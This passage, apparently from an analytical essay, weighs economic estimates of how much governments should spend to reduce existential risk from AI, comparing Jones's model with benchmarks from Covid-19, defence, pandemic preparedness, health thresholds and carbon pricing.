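More effective spending lowers Jones's budget from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the household needs less spending to achieve most of the possible risk reduction. For the last row he adds a future population as large as the present one, whose lives are each worth twice as much as an average American's remaining life. He describes this as tripling the value of life, which would give about 27%. The 29.5% follows if he discounts present lives, but not future ones, for the ten-year wait. This is the only row in which the first dollar pays for itself at full cost, and the best share at that cost is about 4.9%.

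### When the best budget is zero

The household should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's equation, this happens when k × φ × δ₀ × βV is less than 1. With his central values for everything except δ₀, the condition is 423 × δ₀ < 1, so the best budget is zero at any baseline risk below about 0.24%, such as the 0.1% in his example. He also gets zero at a 1% risk if either the removable share or the effectiveness of the money is a fifth of what he assumed.

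At full cost, the threshold is ten times as high, at a risk of about 2.4%. The best budget rises quickly above that level, to 2.7% of output for a risk of 3%, 8.3% for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Someone who expects a 5% chance of extinction within ten years should still want a very large budget. But the median estimates of 5% from AI researchers in 2023 and 3% from AI experts in 2022 covered much longer periods, so the risk over the next decade alone should be lower than either.

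*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the baseline on different grounds. It argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what it would gain by harming or helping them. Anyone who accepts this argument should use a lower risk estimate, which may fall below the threshold.

Jones deals with his uncertainty by solving the model 10 million times with random inputs. He draws the baseline risk from 0% to 2% and the share of that risk that can be removed from 0% to 100%. The part of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate ranges from 0% to 99%. The value of life ranges from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Every value within a range is equally likely.

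| Version | Mean best share | Runs with at least 1% | Runs with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Some weight on future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Baseline risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

These figures have the same mismatch between costs and benefits. At full cost, more than four-fifths of the runs in the first row would give zero.

Using the mean is also a problem because a government has to choose one budget before it knows which run describes the real world, and the average of the best budgets isn't the budget that does best on average. In Jones's accounting, the single share with the highest expected wellbeing is roughly 10%, compared with the mean of 8.1%. At full cost it is zero, because the first dollar returns only about 50 cents on average. But if the baseline risk can be anywhere up to 10%, the first dollar returns about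 $2.60, and the best single share is around 5% of output. At full cost, whether to spend anything therefore depends on the range of risks that Jones allows.

### How much depends on effectiveness

Jones chose the curve that links money to risk without data to fit it to. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari questions the effectiveness figure of 0.01 and suggests that it is less clear what the money would buy than in the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones largely agrees. In his slides from August 2025, he describes the calculation as incomplete until it includes effectiveness, and ends by asking which methods of lowering the risk would work.

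Jones's curve gives a low estimate of how much risk the first dollars remove. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package to remove at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. On Jones's curve, the same money would remove about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth as much. The next table keeps his 1% risk and his value of life, counts the cost of all ten years, and changes only the assumption about how much risk the spending removes.

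| Assumption about the money | Best share of output | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's curve | 0% | 0 |
| Spending 1% more removes 0.01% of the risk | 0.12% | $38 billion |
| Each doubling of spending removes 5% of the risk | 0.9% | $280 billion |
| The first $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points, with falling returns after that | 1.3% | $420 billion |

The two middle assumptions can never give a budget of zero, because they imply that the first dollars are extremely effective. Jones's curve has no cheap early projects, because the return halves only after the country has spent an entire year's output. AI safety probably has some cheap projects, followed by a much steeper fall in returns. The rate in the last row comes from a package that is mostly about pandemics, and nobody knows whether AI research would do as well. Still, Jones's headline figure of 1% of output falls within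 the table's range. It could be right, but he would need better evidence about effectiveness to support it.

Jones doesn't insist on an exact number. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026), who put 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year. In his slides, Jones says a third of that, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. If we count only American lives and value each at $10 million, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or three chances in 100,000. At Shulman and Thornley's rate of risk reduction per dollar, it would lower the risk by about eight times as much.

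Lashkari also doubts that a government can choose its safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most of the proposals he considers would affect both. Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI improvement dramatically. If so, much of the 1% would be lost output rather than research grants, just as most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost output. The budget would then be easier to use up, but the calculation would have to include the AI benefits that people lose, whereas Jones's household never gives up any.

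The model also makes the household commit to one share for the whole period. Lashkari points out that people learn about a danger while deciding how to respond to it. A government could start with a smaller budget, find out which methods work, and then expand them or stop. For decision-makers who distrust all the probabilities, he also suggests choosing the budget that does best in the worst plausible case. That rule would favour a large budget if the worst case is a 10% risk that money can reduce, but no budget if the worst case is that the money achieves nothing.

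### One country pays and every country benefits

Jones doesn't specify who would pay. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on his paper, assumes that each national government would pay on behalf of its own people. Chevalier points out that most of the spending behind Jones's benchmarks protects the people who pay for it. A driver who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, and a government that funds a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. But if AI could kill everyone, a country that lowers the risk also protects all the others, so they have a reason to let it pay.

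World output is about four times US output. If every country spent the same share of its income, each would get four times as much risk reduction for the money it spent as it would by acting alone. In the central case at full cost, the return on the first dollar would rise from 42 cents to $1.69, and the best share would rise from zero to about 1.8% for every country. This assumes that each country values its people's lives in proportion to their income. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because each dollar the United States spent would still return at most 42 cents to Americans, who would be better off leaving the spending to other countries.

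Chevalier thinks free riding could be worse for AI than for other shared dangers, because AI also brings immediate profits. If rich countries limited their AI development, poorer countries, which gain more from fast growth, might take more risks and undo some of the benefit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments face a sharper trade-off between safety and domestic AI progress when they believe other countries aren't taking comparable measures. When Gilson asked about solutions, Jones pointed to the international agreements and institutions that control nuclear weapons, and to a tax on AI chips, but acknowledged that AI may be harder to contain.

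Chevalier also questions how Jones values life. Jones adds up the value of each life to get the value of avoiding extinction, but Chevalier notes that societies may not be willing to pay that sum. That would limit what a government can spend even if the calculation is correct.

### Could the money be spent well?

At $1 million per researcher, a generous figure that includes some compute, $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 people. By the wide count, about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. A safety programme could spend the money much faster on chips, since the largest cloud companies are investing more than twice that much in AI this year. But it would still need people to decide which experiments to run on them, and buying so many chips would raise their price for everyone else.

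Jones's curve ignores these limits. A dollar reduces risk as much in the first year as in the tenth, when there would have been time to train people. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that the post's summary of Jones's argument left out how much risk each dollar removes. The commenter also worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's curve excludes that possibility, because risk in the model can only fall as spending rises.

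Raising the budget over several years would make the money easier to absorb. The country would pay for training and test methods first and add compute as the number of capable teams grew. This approach would suit a danger ten or twenty years away better than one five years away, for which Jones's equation gives the largest yearly share.

### A planner who pays for ever

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to eliminate the risk of extinction from AI. In their mildest one-off case, humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes control and another 1% chance 50 years later. Across their results for this case, the planner would give up at least 12% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks. The share is 25% with 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate.

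Their formula also gives a result for the immediate 1% risk on its own. If w is the share of consumption that the planner gives up, then:

−ln(1 − w) = 1% × (value of a year of life + growth rate ÷ discount rate)

The paper's results imply that a year of life is worth about 10.8 years of consumption. With growth and the discount rate both at 5%, the right side is 0.118 and w is about 11%. With growth at 30% and the discount rate at 3%, w rises to about 19%.

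| | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| What the share measures | Best budget | The most a planner would pay |
| What the money does | Removes part of the risk, with falling returns | Removes all of the risk |
| How long people pay | Ten years | For ever |
| Income growth after AI | Left out | 5–40% a year |
| Value of a year of life, in years' consumption | 4.5 | 10.8 |

The most important difference is that Growiec and Prettner's 12% measures willingness to pay for a reduction in risk. They include no method of lowering the risk, so the figure can't show how much to spend. A person who would pay $500 for a working umbrella shouldn't spend $500 on one that leaks. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is underinvesting in AI safety on a colossal scale, but that follows only if some projects remove enough risk for the money.

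Faced with the same choice as their planner, Jones's household makes a fairly similar one. It would give up about 11% of its income a year for ten years to eliminate a 1% risk. It would pay for a much shorter time than the planner because it cares only about the rest of its own life, at today's standard of living. The planner considers an endless future in which AI makes people vastly richer. That future is worth far more, and the payments are also easier to bear. If incomes grow by 30% a year, people who give up 12% of their consumption are only about six months behind where they would otherwise be.

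Discounting matters more to the planner, because the planner's benefits continue forever. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the risk of extinction itself makes people less patient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. Greater impatience has a small effect in Jones's equation, where tripling the yearly discount rate from 1% to 3%, with the value of life otherwise unchanged, lowers the result from 15.8% to about 13.6%.

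The 12% comes from a version of the model in which extra wealth keeps adding substantially to wellbeing. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats a faster decline in the benefit of extra wealth as more realistic, and the planner would then give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. Jones assumes an even faster decline but gets a less extreme result, because he adjusts his model so that a life is always worth $10 million. Growiec and Prettner instead treat death as no worse than living at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In their preferred version, a year of life is therefore worth about 430 years' consumption, roughly a hundred times Jones's figure.

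## Comparing with spending on other dangers

Published calculations support AI safety budgets ranging from nothing to most of what people consume, largely because nobody knows how much risk the money would remove. Anyone setting a budget can compare these results with what societies already spend to reduce other dangers. The comparison can use a share of national output, such as a country's defence spending, or a price per result, such as what a health service will pay for an extra year of life.

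### Three tests for a borrowed figure

A figure borrowed from spending on another danger has to be in the same units as the AI safety budget. To compare a country's one-time loss with a yearly budget, the decision-maker has to spread the loss over several years and leave out money that people would have spent anyway.

Using the figure as a benchmark for AI safety then depends on three conditions. The original spending must have been well judged. The danger must be about as large as the danger from AI, or the person using the figure must scale it up or down. And the next dollar must achieve about as much in AI safety as it did in the original field. For example, a town that sensibly spends $1 million on a flood wall has no reason to spend $1 million on protection from an equally dangerous volcano if nothing it could buy would stop the lava.

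Spending on another danger can be scaled to account for how large that danger is compared with AI risk. Differences in how effectively spending reduces each danger are harder to adjust for, because doing so requires an estimate of how effective AI safety spending is, which the benchmark was meant to replace.

### Shares of national output

The last column of this table applies four benchmarks to US output of about $31 trillion.

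| Benchmark | Share of output | Same share of US output today |
|---|---|---|
| US output lost to Covid-19 | 4%, once | $1.2 trillion, once |
| NATO's target for core defence | 3.5% a year | $1.1 trillion a year |
| World climate investment, 2024 | just under 2% a year | about $560 billion a year |
| Preventing pandemics like Covid-19 (Shulman and Thornley's ceiling) | 0.1% a year | $32 billion a year |

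Jones opens with the Covid-19 figure but concedes that there is little reason to think the 4% was optimal. As a rough check, *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) calculates the most that Americans should have been willing to give up to avoid the deaths altogether. It multiplies the mortality rate (0.44%) by the value of a year of life (six years' consumption) and the years a typical victim had left (14.5), which gives 38% of one year's consumption. Allowing for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last lowers this to 28%. Jones later describes the 28% as a share of national output, but it is a share of consumption, equivalent to about 19% of output.

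Either figure is far above 4%, but that doesn't prove that losing 4% of output was worthwhile, because the 28% is the value of avoiding every death, and more than a million Americans died anyway. The loss came to about $860 billion. On Hall and colleagues' figures, a typical victim's remaining life was worth 14.5 × $270,000, or $3.9 million, so the loss was worthwhile if it prevented at least 220,000 deaths. They cite an early estimate that social distancing would save 1.24 million lives, which is well above that threshold. Even so, some closures probably prevented very few infections, and a smaller loss might have saved nearly as many people.

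The danger from AI could be much larger than that from Covid-19. Jones's central estimate of the extinction risk, 1%, is more than three times the 0.3% mortality from Covid-19. The average American would also lose about 44 years of life in an extinction, compared with 14.5 for a typical Covid-19 victim. Counted in years of life, a 1% chance of extinction is about ten times as bad as the pandemic. A proportional budget would be 40% of one year's output, or 4% a year for ten years.

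That budget makes sense only if AI safety spending works as well as social distancing did. If social distancing saved 1.24 million lives, it lowered the average American's risk of death by about 0.38 percentage points. On Jones's curve, spending the same share of output on AI safety would lower that risk by about 0.014 percentage points.

Most countries spend more on defence than on guarding against any other danger that may never arrive. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that NATO members spent 2.77% of their combined output on defence in 2025. According to NATO (2026), they have promised to reach 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending such as protecting networks and infrastructure.

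These targets are weak evidence of what protection is worth, because NATO members set them partly to settle who pays. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit* (2026) explains that the declaration setting them cited terrorism and the long-term threat from Russia, and that Spain negotiated an exemption. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, adds that members also wanted to satisfy American demands for Europe and Canada to take on more of the burden.

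War and AI may pose dangers of similar size. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, about 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI. But much defence spending pays for conventional forces that guard against smaller wars. When one country buys more tanks, its rival may do the same, and neither ends up safer. Safety research provokes no such response, so a dollar spent on it could reduce risk more. But armies know roughly what a tank can do, while nobody knows how well today's safety methods will work on much more powerful AI systems.

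Defence spending shows that rich democracies can afford several percent of output every year if they think the danger is serious. It also shows how hard it is to check whether countries meet a spending target. In March 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, reported that every member had met the old 2% target in 2025. By July, revised figures based on actual instead of planned spending put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below it, according to ICDS.

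Climate investment seems a closer comparison, because climate change is also a worldwide danger whose worst effects lie in the future. The world invested roughly $2 trillion in clean energy, electric transport and other climate measures in 2024, but most of that shouldn't count as spending on safety. If a solar farm costs $100 million and a gas plant with the same output would cost $95 million, the investor has spent at most $5 million on protecting the climate and the rest on electricity. A carbon price is a better guide than total investment to whether to spend another dollar, because it applies to each extra tonne of emissions.

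Spending on pandemic preparedness has less of this problem, since few people would buy a network of disease monitors for any other reason. But actual spending may be far too low to use as a benchmark. The Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years and did not get it. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that a working global system would cost about $31 billion a year, or 0.03% of world output.

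Shulman and Thornley instead work out what prevention would be worth. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly probability of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%, so the programme would have to cut that risk by a fifth, which they think is easily achievable.

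This is the best of the four benchmarks for AI because the money goes to prevention before a disaster and the probability comes from experience. Since it counts only pandemics about as bad as Covid-19, it should understate what a government would pay to avoid something that could kill billions. Spending the same share of output on AI safety would come to roughly three to eleven times the $2.7 billion to $9.8 billion estimated earlier for philanthropists and the compute of two leading developers. The comparison is still weak on effectiveness, because most AI safety methods lack the track record that vaccines and disease monitoring have.

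### What a comparison with ice cream can show

In the best-known comparison, Ord told a seminar that humanity spends "less on securing our long-term potential than we do on ice cream", according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Quartr's *The Magnum Ice Cream Company (MICC) Investor Presentation summary* (2025) puts the world ice cream market at €75 billion (about $80 billion) in 2024, which is eight to thirty times the range just given for AI safety.

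A world that spends $80 billion a year on ice cream could spend another $10 billion on safety without hardship, so lack of money can't explain why it doesn't. Free riding is a more likely explanation, because people buy ice cream for themselves, while safety spending also benefits people who don't contribute.

The comparison with ice cream can't show how much more to spend on safety. People who buy ice cream reliably get what they paid for, while the next $10 billion of safety research might achieve a great deal or nothing. Almost any serious purpose looks neglected next to a popular luxury, including purposes on which governments already spend too much. The comparison also counts spending on existential risk narrowly. If it included even a twentieth of climate investment, the total would exceed spending on ice cream.

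Another of Ord's comparisons is more useful. The body that supports the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of about $1.4 million, roughly half the cost of running an average McDonald's restaurant. The restaurant comparison only makes the figure memorable, but Ord also recommends a budget of $80 million a year, and Shulman and Thornley describe what the body could do with more staff and powers, such as investigating suspected breaches. Someone setting budgets can then judge whether those investigations would be worth the money.

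### Prices per healthy year and per life

Health services often judge a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year in full health. American analysts often cite a threshold of $50,000. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure has no particular ethical basis and that nobody has updated it since it became popular in the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and growth would raise it above $100,000. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence long used £20,000 to £30,000, and the government agreed in December 2025 to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000.

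On cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's package saves about 8.1 million years of American life in expectation, at about $49,000 each. Discounting those years at 7% for a decade raises the cost to about $97,000 each. After discounting, the package just meets a threshold of $100,000 per year of life but not one of $50,000, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its individual measures would meet the $50,000 threshold.

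The US health department values a year of life at $611,000, six times the higher threshold. Its figure comes from what people would pay to reduce their own risks, whereas a health threshold is supposed to reflect how much health a fixed budget can buy, since a service that buys an expensive drug has to give up other treatments. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the English health service could gain an additional QALY for about £13,000, so treatments approved at £30,000 may have displaced more health than they produced. A health threshold is the right benchmark for AI safety if the money comes out of the health budget, but it is too strict if the money comes from taxpayers who would otherwise spend it on themselves.

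British safety law can require employers to spend more on a precaution than its benefits are worth. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and since a 1949 court case about a coal mine this has meant that they must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no fixed ratio. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, about twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

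Suppose a regulator applied this rule to AI developers, and an extra safety test would cost £5 million and prevent half a death in expectation. At the British value of about £2 million per death, the benefit is £1 million, so the test would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the rule required developers to spend up to ten times the benefit, they would have to run the test, because it costs only five times the benefit.

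The rule makes most sense for whoever creates the danger. A mine owner profits from exposing other people to risk, so the law requires the owner to err on the side of safety. A treasury has no such reason to overpay, because money spent on a measure that costs ten times its benefit could have saved more people elsewhere. The rule also leaves the problem of estimating effectiveness, since a regulator can't call a cost disproportionate without an estimate of the benefit.

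British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable regardless of the cost of reducing them. For members of the public, the guideline limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from any one hazardous activity. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or ten times that limit. Someone who accepted both figures would have to ask whether the activity should continue at all. Spending more on safety would be enough only if it brought the risk below the limit.

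### One programme, two verdicts

Charities set the toughest standard. Those recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, save a life for roughly $5,000, mostly by protecting young children in poor countries from diseases such as malaria. A VSL of $10 million is 2,000 times as much.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on an AI safety programme to guard against a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. If the programme lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 0.0001 × 5 billion = 500,000 lives in expectation, at $20,000 each. About 18,300 of those lives are American, so if the US government funded the programme and counted only its own residents, the cost would be about $545,000 per life.

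| Risk removed (percentage points) | Cost per American life | Worth it at $10 million? | Cost per life worldwide | Better than a $5,000 charity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $54,500 | Yes | $2,000 | Yes |
| 0.01 | $545,000 | Yes | $20,000 | No |
| 0.001 | $5.5 million | Yes | $200,000 | No |
| 0.0001 | $54.5 million | No | $2 million | No |

The programme passes the government's test if it removes at least 0.00055 percentage points of risk, but it must remove at least 0.04 percentage points to beat the charity. Between those figures, the verdict depends on the benchmark. They differ by a factor of about 73, much less than 2,000, because the comparison with the charity includes lives worldwide, while the government's test includes only American lives. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their whole package costs about $2.2 million per American life, or $80,000 per life worldwide,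 so it passes the government's test but doesn't beat the charity.

Defenders of the higher figure reply that spending on AI safety should be compared with what the next-best use of the money would achieve, which differs between governments and donors. If Congress rejects the programme, the $10 billion will probably go to roads, hospitals or tax cuts at home, where saving another life often costs millions. A donor who decides against AI safety can send the whole sum to a malaria charity.

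The reply describes what governments are likely to do with the money. It doesn't show that they are right to do so, since Congress could also vote for more foreign aid. Anyone who thinks a government should value a foreign child's life as highly as a citizen's will object to the $10 million itself. But rejecting the AI programme wouldn't save that child unless the money went abroad.

The charity's cost per life saved also depends on the size of the donation. GiveWell directs a few hundred million dollars a year, so a donor with $10 billion would soon use up the best opportunities and pay more for each further life. A donor with $10,000 can take the current cost as given. For that donor, the difference in evidence is more important. Researchers have measured in randomised trials how many deaths bed nets prevent, while the AI programme's figure of 0.01 percentage points could easily be ten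 times too high, which would raise its cost to $200,000 per life.

### Why dangers have to be judged together

Benchmarks can also add up to more than a country can afford. A government that applied the 4% benchmark from Covid-19 separately to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would spend 12% of output every year. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail here even if every estimate is correct, because paying to avert one large catastrophe changes how much it is worth paying to avert the next.

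In their simplest example, two disasters are each certain to halve consumption at a later date unless society prevents them. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so it falls steeply as people get poorer. Because welfare is always negative, a total closer to zero is better.

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
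|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

When society faces both disasters, it would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one of them. Preventing either one costs only 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Yet the best choice is to fund one project and accept the other disaster. Paying for the first project makes society poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Society would then give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the second disaster, which is less than the 35% cost.

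Other dangers can also strengthen the case for acting. If only one of the disasters threatened, society would give up just 33% to prevent it, and the project would fail. The second disaster raises that to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer later place more value on what they could save. A study of AI alone could therefore recommend too little spending if nobody deals with the other dangers, or too much if governments already spend heavily on them.

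A government also can't find the best set of projects by starting with the best single project and working down the list. It has to compare every combination. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces three catastrophes, A, B and C. If it can prevent only one, preventing A is best. Preventing all three is better still, but the best choice is to prevent B and C and leave A.

They also applied the method to rough figures for seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With a moderate aversion to large losses, society should prevent all except climate change and earthquakes. With a stronger aversion, it should add climate change to the list and remove bioterrorism and storms. The figures are speculative and don't cover AI, so the results illustrate the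 method but are not a guide to which dangers to ignore.

Some safety measures reduce several dangers at once. If a filter that stops AI models from helping to design pathogens also lowers the risk of bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck's method can treat the reductions in AI risk and bioterrorism risk as a single project. Counting the filter's full cost against AI safety alone would make it look too expensive.

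How much this matters for an AI budget depends on how much the other projects are worth. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) adds deaths to the model and estimates that people would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid major pandemics. Under the 2015 rule, with moderate aversion to losses, a government that had already funded a project worth 10% of consumption should fund another only if its benefits exceed its costs by at least about 11%. If the first project was worth 50%, the benefits of the second would have to be at least double its costs. An 11% correction is trivial compared with the uncertainty about whether AI safety spending works. So a government can usually assess spending 0.1% of output on AI safety without considering its other projects, but it would need to consider them before spending Jones's 15.8%.

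## Using a carbon tax as the model

Climate policy puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide, and AI policy could borrow from it in two independent ways. Carbon prices show how much societies will pay to avoid a shared danger, so a finance ministry could use them to judge its AI safety budget. A government could also copy the design of the carbon tax to charge AI developers, for example by taxing chips.

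### Two ways to price a tonne

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Economists estimate it with models that calculate the losses emissions cause, such as poor harvests and storm damage, and discount future losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. In a 2019 rule, the EPA counted only damage inside the United States and got $1 a tonne at a 7% discount rate and $8 at 3%. In 2023, it used newer models and lower discount rates, and counted damage worldwide. For a tonne emitted in 2030, it got $140 at 2.5% and $380 at 1.5%.

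Britain has based its official carbon value on its emissions targets since 2009. According to BEIS's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions*, a guide from the former business department, the value is the cost of the last and most expensive cut needed to meet the target. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) puts it at £273 a tonne for 2025, give or take 50%, rising to £398 by 2050 as the cheaper cuts run out. This method needs no estimate of damage, but it depends on a sound target, because a weaker one would lower the value even though a tonne would do no less harm.

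The US government has stopped using a carbon value. The official figure was $42 under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden, according to climate reporter Lisa Friedman. In May 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in its *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that "few to none" of their cases would need such a figure, because the uncertainties were too great. The next month, the EPA proposed repealing limits on power plants without pricing the climate damage, Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026, the agency announced that it would no longer regulate greenhouse gases, according to the Associated Press's *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026).

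The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, by an economist who worked on the Biden-era estimates, accepts that nobody can meaningfully price centuries of climate damage. But it rejects this as a reason for governments to do nothing: "Unquantifiable does not mean small." It suggests that a future US administration could do without a social cost of carbon, as Britain does.

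### The yardstick

Each year the world emits roughly 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases and produces roughly $120 trillion of output. Multiplying those emissions by a carbon price gives a total that can be compared with output. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) reports the average price and the revenue.

| | Per tonne of world emissions | Total | Share of world output |
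|---|---|---|---|
| US damage estimate under Biden, since dropped | $190 | $10.5 trillion | 8.7% |
| Average price now charged, if it covered every tonne | $21 | $1.2 trillion | 1.0% |
| Revenue that governments collected in 2025 | about $2 | $107 billion | 0.09% |

The middle row happens to match Jones's headline figure of 1% of output, but it doesn't support his figure, because these totals are the tax's revenue rather than its cost to the economy. When a steelmaker pays $1 million in carbon tax, the government has $1 million more to spend or return, and the country as a whole is no poorer. The country loses only what people give up to avoid the tax, such as the extra cost of a cleaner furnace.

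Suppose a tax of $100 a tonne leads emitters to cut 11 billion of the 55 billion tonnes. They pay tax on the other 44 billion, so revenue is $4.4 trillion, or 3.7% of world output. The easiest cuts cost almost nothing and the last ones cost just under $100, because paying the tax is cheaper than cutting more. If costs rise evenly, the average cut costs $50 a tonne. The real cost is then 11 billion × $50 = $550 billion, which is about 0.5% of output and an eighth of the revenue.

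Safety research uses staff time and chips that could have been used for something else, so spending on it should be compared with the cost of cutting emissions, which is the smaller number. Carbon prices now cover about 29% of world emissions, or 16 billion tonnes. If a price of $21 a tonne has cut those emissions by a tenth, the cuts cost about $19 billion a year. That is about two to seven times the earlier partial estimate of AI safety spending, $2.7 billion to $9.8 billion. This comparison supports spending more on AI safety, but not hundreds of billions more. However, the one-tenth cut is a guess, and the $19 billion excludes the cost of climate regulations and subsidies.

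It is also unclear whether "societies" accept even this much. Europe and Central Asia raise more than 85% of carbon pricing revenue, at an average price of $68, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Revenue from carbon taxes, as opposed to permits, fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada scrapped its charge on fuel.

The two ways of pricing carbon can also be used to price a percentage point of AI risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the damage method gives about $6.5 trillion, counting only Americans. The target method can use the earlier example, in which each doubling of total spending from $5 billion removes 5% of the remaining risk. A government that aimed to lower the risk from 5% to about 4.5% would then pay about $60 billion per percentage point for the last bit of reduction. The damage price is about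 a hundred times higher, so on these assumptions the target is far too weak.

### What a charge on AI would need

Jones ends his paper by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. He doesn't answer the question, but we can roughly estimate the revenue. The largest cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion in 2026, so a 1% tax on that investment would raise up to $7 billion. Raising the $100 billion a year that Jones considers straightforward to justify would require a tax of about 14%, if the companies didn't invest less in response.

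Setting a tax to correct developers' behaviour is harder than setting one to fund research, which only has to raise enough money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rate of a corrective tax should match the harm done by one more unit of whatever the government taxes. This works only if officials can measure the unit and estimate the harm per unit, and if harm actually rises with the number of units.

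| Unit | How a government could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records | A chip that forecasts the weather pays as much as one that trains a dangerous model |
| Training compute | Cloud companies' logs of large jobs | Better methods reach the same ability with less compute |
| Tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write | Customers' bills | Misses training and much of a developer's internal use |

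Measurement is the easiest of the three, though even tokens are hard to measure reliably. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that the same sentence contains different numbers of tokens in different languages and models, and that a provider could under-report them. Companies that run freely available models on their own machines would have no bills to inspect.

The harm per unit is far less certain. The hypothetical disaster described at the start would cost $103 trillion, counting deaths. If it has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual harm is $103 billion, or 15 cents per dollar the cloud companies invest. If the chance is 1%, the harm is $1.47 per dollar. Expert estimates of catastrophic risk differ by more than this factor of ten.

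A flat tax set at the correct average could still be wrong. If 1% of the investment creates all the danger, the tax should be about $15 per dollar on that part and zero on the rest. A flat tax of 15 cents per dollar would overcharge hospitals that use AI to read scans, and charge the dangerous projects only a hundredth of what they should pay.

### An offset of $45,000 per researcher

One forum post estimated the cost of undoing the harm instead of the harm itself. It used a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that another $10 million of funding would remove 1% of the existential risk from AI. At that rate, removing all of it would cost $1 billion. Divided among 20,000 AI researchers, that is $50,000 each, although the post gives $45,000 a year. According to the post, an employer could instead hire one safety researcher, paid $100,000, for every two people doing capability research.

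The answer depends almost entirely on the $10 million figure. The table repeats the calculation with two earlier assumptions about effectiveness: a 5% cut in the remaining risk for each doubling of a $5 billion total, and the default settings of Rethink Priorities' calculator.

| Assumption | Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Cost of removing all of it, in proportion | Charge per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
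| 2017 estimate | $10 million | $1 billion | $50,000 |
| 5% per doubling | about $730 million | $73 billion | $3.6 million |
| Rethink Priorities' defaults | $13–33 billion | $1.3–3.3 trillion | $67–167 million |

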